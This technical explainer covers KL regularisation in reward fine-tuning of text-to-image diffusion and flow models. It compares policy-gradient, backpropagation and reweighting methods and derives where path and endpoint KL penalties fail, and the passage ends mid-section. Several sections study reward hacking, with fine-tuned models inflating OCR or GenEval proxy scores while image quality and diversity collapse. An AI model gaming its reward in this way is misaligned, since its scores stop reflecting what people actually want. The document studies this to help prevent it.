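# Limits of KL regularisation for keeping fine-tuned text-to-image models close to their reference model

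## What is KL regularisation and why is it used on image models?

KL regularisation is a way to limit how far a generative model moves from its starting point during fine-tuning. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX first learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Developers then often train it again using a reward, which is a number that a program or another neural network gives to each generated image, for example for spelling a requested word correctly. The model before this second round of training is the reference model. KL regularisation subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the fine-tuned model departs from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity for comparing two probability distributions, measures this departure.

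Developers add the penalty because the reward measures only part of what people want from a picture, so a model can raise its score while its pictures get worse in ways the reward doesn't measure. The reference model already produces varied and mostly plausible pictures, and developers hope that a model that stays close to it will keep those qualities as its score rises.

### From noise to image, one decision at a time

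A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During initial training, developers add random noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to predict the cleaner version from the noisier one and the caption. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise, written $x_T$, and applies the network $T$ times, producing $x_{T-1}$, $x_{T-2}$ and so on down to the finished image $x_0$. In many samplers, each step is partly random because the sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose average the network predicts.

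Flow-matching models, a newer kind that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) and FLUX.1-dev, use a straight line between an image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$. The point at time $t$ is $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$. The network learns the velocity along that line, $x_1 - x_0$, and generation follows the predicted velocity backwards from $t=1$ to $t=0$. Ordinary sampling adds no further randomness, so for a given prompt the starting noise determines the image.

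Reinforcement learning, the usual tool for training on a reward, requires the probability of the model's output. For a finished image, that probability is impractical to compute because it sums over every route from noise to that image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy, meaning the rule that picks the action, is the model's Gaussian for that step, and its probabilities are easy to compute exactly. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the scorer rates the finished image, so the whole chain is trained on one number with no indication of which steps earned it.

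### Three ways to train on a reward

Policy-gradient methods use this chain of decisions directly. The model generates images, the scorer rates them, and training makes every step on the way to a high-scoring image more probable. In symbols, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $r$ the reward and $\theta$ the network's weights. The reward can be any program that returns a number. Black and colleagues named their version DDPO; independently and in the same year, Fan, Watkins and colleagues, in *DPOK*, arrived at the same kind of update. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, extended it to flow models, which lack the random steps that the formula requires. Their sampler adds noise at each step and corrects for it, so that in theory the distribution of images at every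 noise level stays the same. It generates a group of images per prompt and scores each one relative to the group, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. DDPO and Flow-GRPO also clip updates that change a step's probability too much at once. Clipping compares the model with its own recent version, however, so many small permitted updates can still carry it a long way from the reference model.

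Developers can backpropagate through the reward if their scorer is a neural network. They calculate how each pixel affects the score and use that to update the image model's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which carries the gradient back through the image decoder and, in its full form, through all 50 sampling steps. Fan and colleagues had avoided this method because it takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. A variant, DRaFT-K, goes back through only the last K steps. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reaches higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning. DRaFT cannot work directly with a reward that counts spelling mistakes, because a count has no useful gradient.

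A third family of methods keeps the ordinary training loss and changes the weight of each example. The model generates images, the scorer rates them, and the model then trains on its own images, with more weight on the better ones. Black and colleagues tested an early form, reward-weighted regression, with weights that rise exponentially with the reward, and found it less effective than DDPO. It treats the finished image as a single action and uses the training loss to approximate the image's true log-probability. Later versions weight each image by how far it scores above or below its group, so that poor images push the model away. Despite this approximation, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, cite training up to about 50 times faster than with policy gradients over the denoising steps, at comparable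 reward and image quality.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward until performance on the true objective falls. It is also called over-optimisation, a more neutral term because the process doesn't require any intent from the model.

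Text rendering gives a clear case. The prompt contains a phrase in quotation marks, such as a shop window announcing "diamond sale", and an optical character recognition (OCR) program reads the generated image. The reward in Flow-GRPO is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right),$$

where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits that would turn the recognised text into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. The released code ignores capitals and spaces, according to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), so one wrong letter in "diamond sale" costs one eleventh of the reward. The code also gives full marks whenever the phrase occurs anywhere in the recognised text. The formula has no term for the size of the letters, for the jewellery in the window or for anything else in the prompt.

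Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained FLUX.1-dev on this reward with Flow-GRPO. The average score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 training steps and to 0.95 after 400. As it rose, the letters grew and the scenery behind them became sparser. In one example, a map became a giant banner with none of the map's features. Part of the cause was that the OCR program had trouble reading slanted lettering, so large, upright letters were a safer way to score well. One image scored only 0.50 because its words ran at an angle, although the text was correct to a human reader.

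The same team then asked 21 people to choose the best images from the original model, two Flow-GRPO checkpoints and the team's own method. On general quality, the original model got 33% of the votes, the checkpoint with a score of 0.87 got 18%, and the one with 0.95 got 8%. On text accuracy, people mostly declared a tie between the three trained models. The last part of training therefore made the text easier for the OCR program to read, but brought little improvement in spelling that a human reader would notice.

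This was a small study, with 20 sets of images, by the developers of a competing method. Liu and colleagues themselves saw very little of the problem on SD3.5-M with a well-tuned penalty. But *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which proposes a different remedy, also reports that text takes up a growing share of the image as training goes on, and that separate "gold" scores fall while the proxy reward rises.

Over-optimisation can also reduce diversity, which in this literature means how much the images for one prompt differ when only the random seed changes. For example, a model that has lost diversity may generate attractive images of zebras that all look much the same.

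Both failures involve drift, a change in the distribution of generated images relative to the reference model. Some drift is necessary, since a model that did not drift at all would have learned nothing from the reward. For example, Fan and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion tended to generate whiskey-related images for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name, and that fine-tuning on a human-preference reward led it to generate the flowers instead. Any penalty on drift also discourages that correction.

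### What the penalty computes

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model generates a photograph half the time and a drawing half the time for the prompt "a cat", and that after fine-tuning it generates 90% photographs and 10% drawings. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two splits were equal, and is positive otherwise. The usual penalty is this reverse KL, which averages over the fine-tuned model's own images. The forward KL swaps the roles of the two models and averages over the reference model's images, which gives about 0.51 in this example.

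KL-regularised fine-tuning then looks for the model $p_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The KL coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. To see what β does, let the reward in the cat example be 1 for a photograph and 0 for a drawing, and compare three possible models:

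| Photographs / drawings | Expected reward | Reverse KL | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| 90% / 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | **0.72** | 0.16 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 | **0.93** | 0.65 | −0.39 |

Of the three models, the one that never produces drawings is best when the coefficient β is low, the one that keeps some drawings is best when β is moderate, and the one unchanged from the reference is best when β is high. β therefore sets the balance between reward and variety. The right value depends on the scale of the reward and on how the training code computes the penalty, so published values are hard to compare. On the same GenEval task (a test of object counts, colours and positions), *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025)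 settled on β = 0.001, while Passaro and colleagues tried values from 1 to 4.

Training code cannot directly compute the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and reference models' distributions of finished images, so it either adds up the divergence at each denoising step or penalises the squared difference between the two networks' predictions. This squared difference is related to the KL divergence in the objective but is not the same quantity.

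### Where the penalty came from

In 2023, Fan and colleagues took this penalty from work on language models and applied it to the reinforcement learning of text-to-image models. They wanted to improve on an earlier method, which trained a model on a fixed set of its own images weighted by reward. That method made images match their prompts better, but the images were often over-saturated or didn't look like photographs. Fan and colleagues suspected that the fixed dataset was the cause, so they proposed training on fresh images from the current model instead.

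They wrote that a model trained on fresh images purely for a learned reward may overfit to that reward and discount the "skill" of the initial model more than is warranted. The KL term was meant to prevent this by acting as a second, implicit reward for staying close to the initial model. The code evaluates the term on new images at every update, so it covers the images the model currently generates, whereas a penalty on a fixed dataset covers only the images in that dataset. They therefore expected the online version to be better at maximising the two rewards together. In a small test on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", the run without the penalty produced garish colours and unnatural shapes.

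A language model's output is the whole sequence of words, so it makes sense to compute the KL divergence over the sequence. An image model also produces a sequence, with one image per denoising step, but only the final image matters. Fan and colleagues would have preferred to penalise only the divergence between the two models' distributions of final images. They used the sum of the divergences over the denoising steps instead, because it can be computed and is never smaller than the divergence for the final image.

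Their stated concern was the model's skill, which in practice meant image quality. Two years later, in Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues also counted a loss of diversity as reward hacking, and used the KL term to counter losses of both quality and diversity. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* leaves the penalty out of most of its experiments because the penalty slows training.

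### The usual rewards and measures

GenEval tests whether a model can compose a scene from a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow". An object detector checks the number, colours and positions of the objects. Flow-GRPO uses GenEval as a training reward with partial credit, so a picture of three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. GenEval and the OCR reward are often called verifiable because a rule determines the score, but the average reward can be high even when many images are not fully correct. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, training raised the average OCR reward from 0.54 to 0.92 on 200 test prompts, but only 64% of images earned full marks, up from 19%.

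Preference rewards are meant to predict human taste. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences between images. CLIP is a network that places images and text in a common space. ImageReward is similar but uses BLIP, another vision-language network. All three return a single number for an image and its prompt.

Measuring drift requires a comparison between two sets of images. The Fréchet distance converts each image to a list of features with a pretrained network and compares the averages and the spreads of the two sets:

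$$\mathrm{FD}(p,q)=\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q-2(\Sigma_q^{1/2}\Sigma_p\Sigma_q^{1/2})^{1/2}\big),$$

with $\mu$ for the mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the features. With features from a network named Inception-v3 it goes by FID, and researchers normally use it to compare generated images with real photographs. Passaro and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the reference model instead, prompt by prompt, on 64 images from each. Their figures often exceed 100, far above ordinary FID values, and mean something only in relation to one another.

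DreamSim is a measure of visual similarity trained to match human judgement. DreamSim diversity is the average DreamSim distance between pairs of images generated from the same prompt. It is zero if all the images are identical. SD3.5-M scores 0.302 on GenEval prompts.

Preference scores cannot replace a measure of diversity. PickScore rates each image separately, so the average over a hundred images does not measure how much they differ from one another. If a model replaced its varied images for a prompt with copies of the highest-scoring one, the average would go up.

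Passaro and colleagues observed something close to this when training SD3.5-M on GenEval with a weak penalty. Within the first 30 training steps, the average ImageReward on GenEval prompts, which was not used in training, rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while DreamSim diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179.

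## Does the KL penalty measure how far the images have moved?

The KL penalty measures how much the denoising process has changed, and only indirectly how much the images have changed. Endpoint KL, the quantity in the objective, compares the two models' distributions of finished images. Path KL, which training code computes or approximates, compares their whole denoising trajectories. Path KL is never smaller than endpoint KL, so a small path KL guarantees a small endpoint KL, though some common simplifications remove this guarantee. A large path KL is harder to interpret because endpoint KL could still be small.

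### From finished images to denoising steps

The probability of a finished image $x_0$ sums over every trajectory that ends there. Leaving out the prompt,

$$p_\theta(x_0)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,dx_1\cdots dx_T .$$

Endpoint KL requires this integral for both models, but Fan and colleagues point out that it has no known closed form. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why KL-regularised training does not carry over easily from language models, where the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words.

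Whole trajectories are much easier to compare. Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so the probability of $x_T$ cancels when one divides one model's trajectory probability by the other's. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum over steps. Averaging that sum over the fine-tuned model's own trajectories gives

$$\text{path KL}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

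Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, describe replacing endpoint KL with this sum as typical practice.

Each term in the sum compares two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and different means, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. For a next image $y$, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

$$\frac{\|y-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|y-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

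If $y$ comes from the fine-tuned model, its average squared distance from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ exceeds its average squared distance from $\mu_\theta$ by exactly $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. The KL divergence of the step is therefore

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The same change in the average next image thus costs more when the sampler adds less noise.

In a flow model, the two means differ only because the two networks predict different velocities, $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$. For the noisy sampler in Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues obtain

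$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{step}}=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of added noise. The code needs only one extra prediction per step, from the reference network at the same noisy image.

The factor in front of the squared difference is the time weight. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t=s\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $s$ is an adjustable noise level, and the time weight then simplifies to

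$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s}+\frac{s}{2}\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

The KL penalty weights velocity differences heavily near the clean image ($t=0$) and lightly near pure noise ($t=1$). It penalises the same difference 81 times as much at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$.

### What a small path KL guarantees

Path KL splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{path KL}=\text{endpoint KL}+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

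The last term compares the routes the two models take to the same finished image. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so path KL is an upper bound on endpoint KL. Fan and colleagues prove the same bound from the data processing inequality, which states that discarding information, in this case the route, cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

The path KL is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images, so if it is small, the fine-tuned model's images must be distributed much like the reference model's, whatever the reward was. By Pinsker's inequality, a path KL of 0.02 means that the probability of any category of image has changed by at most 10 percentage points. If half of the reference model's images were drawings, at least 40% of the fine-tuned model's images would still be drawings.

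This guarantee weakens quickly as the KL grows, and once the KL reaches 2, Pinsker's inequality no longer rules out any change in the image distribution. The bound also holds only on average over prompts. An average KL of 0.02 over 100 prompts is compatible with a KL of 2 on one prompt and no change on the other 99.

Flow-GRPO computes the penalty on noisy 10-step trajectories but uses 40 steps to generate images after training, so the bound strictly covers only images from the 10-step sampler.

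### A positive penalty with unchanged images

A two-variable example shows how the penalty can be positive when the images have not changed. Let the starting noise $x_1$ be a single number from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model makes its "image" in one step:

$$x_0=a\,x_1+\text{noise of variance }0.64 .$$

The reference model has $a=0.6$. The variance of $x_0$ is then $0.36+0.64=1$, so the finished images also follow a standard Gaussian. Suppose fine-tuning changes $a$ to $-0.6$. The variance is still 1 and the mean is still 0, so the distribution of images is the same and the endpoint KL is zero.

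The average next image has changed, however, from $0.6x_1$ to $-0.6x_1$. The squared difference is $1.44x_1^2$, which averages 1.44, so the path KL is

$$\frac{1.44}{2\times0.64}=1.125\text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The whole amount comes from the term that compares routes. Starting noise that used to lead to positive values now tends to lead to negative ones, and the reverse. Someone who looked at a thousand images from each model could not tell which was which, but with β = 0.1 the penalty would cancel more than a tenth of a point of reward.

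Passaro and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that the usual penalty acts on the sampling process, while diversity and similarity to the reference model are properties of the finished images. It is hard to know how much of the path KL in a real image model comes from changed routes, because separating out that part would require the endpoint KL.

Changing routes earns a model no reward, and Passaro and colleagues show that if training could choose any distribution over trajectories, the best one would have a route term of zero. Path KL would then equal endpoint KL at the optimum. But a real model cannot choose freely, because its starting noise always comes from the same Gaussian.

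### The penalty as a cost of steering

Stochastic control, the mathematics of steering random processes, helps to explain what this restriction does. In this view, the reference model is a process that drifts from noise to an image, and fine-tuning adds a steering force $u_t$ at each moment. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, use a classical theorem by Girsanov to show that path KL equals the expected steering effort:

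$$\text{path KL}=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u_t\|^2\,dt\right].$$

For the sampler above, $u_t$ is the velocity difference times $\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}$, so this is the continuous version of the sum over steps.

The control view also supports using the penalty. In *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) treat the fine-tuned network's output as the control and prove that a large enough KL coefficient makes the best control unique. Their training algorithm then converges to it at a geometric rate.

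The optimal control under a path KL penalty can still produce different images from those that are optimal under an endpoint KL penalty. In the two-variable example, let the reward be $x_0$ and let β = 1. Shifting the whole distribution of images up by $m$ adds $m$ to the expected reward. The endpoint KL of this shift is $m^2/2$, so the best shift under the endpoint objective is 1. Its path KL is $m^2/(2\times0.64)$, because the noise in the step has variance 0.64, so the best shift under the path objective is 0.64.

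The difference depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the image. If the step's noise variance fell to 0.01, with $a$ increased to keep the overall variance at 1, the best shift would be only 0.01. If the step's noise variance were 1 and $a$ were 0, the starting noise would not affect the image, and the two objectives would agree.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. With reward $r$ and coefficient β, the best model under path KL has the joint distribution

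$$p^*(x_T,x_0)=p_{\text{ref}}(x_T,x_0)\exp\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\beta}+V(x_T)\right),$$

where $V(x_T)=-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_T\big]$ is lower for starting noise with better prospects. The endpoint objective would give high-reward images the full factor $e^{r/\beta}$. The extra factor $e^{V}$ cancels part of it, because the model can't draw promising starting noise more often. It can only improve what it makes from each draw.

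They fix this by adding so much noise early in the trajectory that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise, which they call a memoryless schedule. In the notation used here, the schedule is $\sigma_t^2=2t/(1-t)$, which corresponds to a Flow-GRPO noise level of $s=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The time weight is also smallest at this noise level. They prove that KL-regularised training with this schedule reaches the distribution that optimises the endpoint objective, and that developers can then generate images with any amount of noise, including none. The proof assumes that the reference model is perfectly trained and that fine-tuning finds the exact optimum.

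The schedule's formula gives infinite noise at the very start, and *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports that an implementation has to cap the noise there and take smaller steps for accuracy. Flow-GRPO uses much less noise. Liu and colleagues found that raising $s$ from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and that still more noise eventually ruined the images and left a reward of zero. Training with another schedule also ties the fine-tuned model to that schedule when it generates images, according to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026).

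### Why deterministic samplers have no usable step KL

Without added noise, each model has exactly one possible next image for a given $x_t$. The KL divergence of the step is zero if the two models' next images are identical and infinite if they differ at all, because each model then gives zero probability to the other's result. In the formula, the time weight grows without limit as $\sigma_t$ approaches zero. Reducing the noise level $s$ from 0.7 to 0.1 already makes the weight about 32 times larger.

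Endpoint KL does not have this problem. Suppose the reference model outputs its starting noise, $x_0=x_1$, and the fine-tuned model outputs $x_0=-x_1$. Both make standard Gaussian images, so the endpoint KL is zero, but the path KL is infinite. Similarly, a small change in a deterministic image model can give a finite endpoint KL that the step formula cannot recover.

Flow-GRPO adds noise for its policy-gradient updates, and this noise therefore also makes the step KL finite. The same happens in *CrystalGRPO* (2026), which applies the same sampler to models that predict crystal structures. The alternative is to keep the squared velocity difference and drop the factor that becomes infinite.

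### From path KL to the velocity penalty

Many methods do exactly that. Their velocity penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2\big],$$

with either no time weight or one chosen for convenience. It requires no noisy sampler, so it suits the fast methods that train on re-weighted finished images. These methods add fresh noise to a finished image and compare the two networks at the result, without following the trajectory that produced the image.

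Passaro and colleagues list the time weights in several such methods. The table compares the weights in three of these methods, ORW-CFM-W2, RAM and AdvantageFlow, with the weight that path KL requires under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. Each row is scaled to equal 1 halfway through denoising.

| Penalty | Time weight | Near the clean image ($t=0.1$) | Halfway ($t=0.5$) | Near pure noise ($t=0.9$) |
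|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path KL | $(1-t)/t$ | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RAM | $2t$ | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| AdvantageFlow | $t^2$ | 0.04 | 1 | 3.24 |

RAM and AdvantageFlow weight velocity changes most heavily at the times where path KL weights them least. Near the clean image, at $t=0.1$, a velocity change has 45 times less relative weight in RAM than in path KL, and 225 times less in AdvantageFlow. Their penalties can therefore be small while the path KL is large, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee a small endpoint KL. Multiplying the penalty by a constant doesn't fix this in continuous time, because the path KL weight grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero. Changing the noise schedule doesn't help either, because $(1-t)/t$ is the smallest weight that any level of sampler noise gives.

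The penalty can also differ from path KL because it is evaluated at re-noised images, which are finished images with fresh noise added. Path KL is an average over the noisy images that the fine-tuned model passes through as it generates. For a perfectly trained reference model, these intermediate images have the same distribution as re-noised ones. After reward fine-tuning, the two distributions may no longer match. The penalty may then compare the networks at noisy images that rarely occur during generation and miss differences at those that do occur.

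The choice of images also determines which KL divergence, if any, the penalty bounds. Swapping two Gaussians with equal variance leaves the squared difference between their means unchanged, so forward and reverse path KL differ only in which model's noisy images they average over. With the correct time weights, an average over the reference model's trajectories bounds the forward KL, and an average over the fine-tuned model's trajectories bounds the reverse KL. An average over re-noised images from the fine-tuned model does not, in general, guarantee either bound.

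In 2023, Fan and colleagues tested this kind of penalty on a fixed set of images from the reference model. It corrected some of the visual faults of their supervised baseline better than evening out the weights of the training images did, but a strong penalty also lowered the reward considerably.

Code that computes every step KL correctly may still not follow the exact gradient of the path KL. Changing the network affects path KL in two ways: it changes how much the two models differ at a given noisy image, and it changes which noisy images the model will reach later. Fan and colleagues keep only the first effect, because the second requires adding up all future step KLs at every step. They report that the shorter version already works well. Without the second effect, the penalty pulls each step towards the reference model but does not train early steps to avoid noisy images where the two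 models will differ at later steps.

The velocity penalty's value is not an estimate of endpoint KL, but the penalty is still useful. It is zero when the two networks agree, and Passaro and colleagues keep it to stabilise training and limit drift. They also add a penalty on the generated images.

### Probability and appearance

Exact endpoint KL would solve the problems with routes, noise and time weights, but it would still not measure how different the images look. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to images, not on whether the images resemble each other.

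Suppose a fine-tuned model generates only images from a subset that had a total probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference model, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Each of these images is now 1,000 times as likely as before, so the endpoint KL is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. If the subset contained only one pose against one background, a user who tried several seeds would notice the repetition at once.

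Reward-based selection narrows the output in a similar way. Keeping only the highest-scoring image from each batch of 1,000 generated by the reference model produces a distribution with an endpoint KL of about 5.9 nats. Anil and colleagues use this relationship between selection and KL to control endpoint KL without computing it, by fine-tuning a model on images that pass a selection rule.

Now compare a change that is spread thinly over the whole image. SD3.5-M works on a compressed version of the picture called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the latent has $16\times128\times128=262{,}144$ numbers. Treat these as independent Gaussians and shift each one by 1% of its standard deviation. Each shift costs $0.01^2/2=0.00005$ nats, and together they cost

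$$262{,}144\times0.00005=13.1\text{ nats}.$$

This is almost twice the penalty for losing 999 in every 1,000 of the reference model's images, for a change that might look like a very slight tint. The tint is penalised more because KL divergence adds up small changes over very many coordinates, while a loss of variety adds only the negative logarithm of the fraction of images that remains. Real latents are neither Gaussian nor independent, so the exact figure would differ in an actual model.

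In the cat example, the reference model made photographs and drawings equally often, and removing every drawing gave a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. Shifting each coordinate of the Gaussian latent by 0.23% of a standard deviation gives the same divergence.

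## What does the KL-regularised objective itself allow?

Even with an exact endpoint KL and perfect training, the best model under the KL-regularised objective can produce mostly flawed images, or a narrow set of good ones. A single coefficient, β, scales the penalty for departing from the reference model, and a large enough reward can outweigh that penalty.

### The optimum is a reweighted reference model

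For a given prompt, multiply the reference model's probability of each image $x$ by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\big].$$

A short proof in *DreOPD* (2026), which proposes a training method for flow models, shows that $q$ is the only optimum if the reward is bounded. Rearranging the definition of $q$ gives $r(x)=\beta\ln\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective for any model $p$ gives

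$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second is zero if $p=q$ and negative otherwise, so $q$ is the best possible model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that these reweighted distributions also have the highest expected reward of any distribution with the same KL.

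The constant $Z$ cancels when one compares two images $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each additional β of reward therefore makes an image about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

### How a rare artefact takes over

Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's images contain an artefact that the scorer wrongly scores as a success, giving these images a proxy reward of 1 and all others 0. At β = 0.2, the images with the artefact have a total weight of $0.001\times e^{5}=0.148$, against 0.999 for all others, so they make up about 13% of the optimal model's output. At β = 0.1, their weight is $0.001\times e^{10}=22$, and they make up about 96%.

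The change is abrupt because a model that produces only artefacts has a KL divergence of $\ln 1000=6.9$ nats from the reference model. At β = 0.2 this gives a penalty of 1.38, more than the reward of 1, but at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.69. The artefacts reach half of the output at β ≈ 0.145. Making them a thousand times rarer under the reference model, at one in a million, would only halve this threshold to β ≈ 0.072, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of their rarity.

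The same calculation applies if the rare images are the ones that users want, such as the flowers for the prompt "Four roses". If a correction like this and an artefact have the same reward and are equally rare, an objective with a single β favours them equally. This is one reason to penalise only suspect images, as *GARDO* (2025) proposes.

In this example, the expected reward equals the share of artefacts, so two models with the same reward are equally flawed, regardless of β. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result in real training. The KL penalty slowed reward growth, but runs with and without it showed similar flaws once they reached comparable rewards. That comparison was qualitative, and the paper proposes a different remedy.

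### Why reward alone leads to a single image

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that, without any penalty, the model with the highest expected reward produces one image per prompt. Giving any probability to a lower-scoring image reduces the expected reward.

Their proof uses a Lagrange multiplier μ to enforce the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to maximise becomes

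$$\int p(x)\,\big(r(x)-\mu\big)\,dx+\mu .$$

If some image had a reward above μ, giving it more probability would increase this quantity without limit, so μ must be at least the maximum reward. Any image with a reward below μ should get zero probability. If μ were above the maximum, every image would get zero probability, so μ must equal the maximum, and only the image with the highest reward gets any probability. If several images tie for the maximum, any mixture of them is optimal.

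Jena and colleagues call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the result is about lost diversity rather than a flawed proxy. The proof sets no condition on what the reward measures, so it also holds for a perfect measure of how much a person likes each image. With that reward, someone who asked for four pictures would get four copies of their favourite.

The argument also explains why dropout, a proposed remedy, failed. The DRaFT paper reports that the images still collapsed when dropout switched off random parts of the reward network during training. Averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward with its own best image.

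The proof assumes that the reward is not flat at its maximum. The OCR reward violates this assumption because every image in which the program reads the requested text earns 1. Without a penalty, a varied set of such images earns the same reward as a repetitive one, so the objective allows collapse but does not require it.

With a positive β and a bounded reward, the optimum gives some probability to every image that the reference model can generate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show for image models in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the optimum collapses completely in the limit as β approaches zero. They also argue that because the KL penalty is evaluated only on images that the current model generates, once a kind of image stops appearing in the training samples, nothing pushes the model to bring it back. In their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SD3.5-M, a method that adds incentives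 for diversity kept more variety than KL-penalised training at the same reward. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports collapse despite a KL penalty.

### Common settings and narrow targets

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study how narrow the optimum is at practical values of β in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at ICLR 2026. They analyse the optimal distribution itself, which they call the target, so their conclusions don't depend on the training algorithm.

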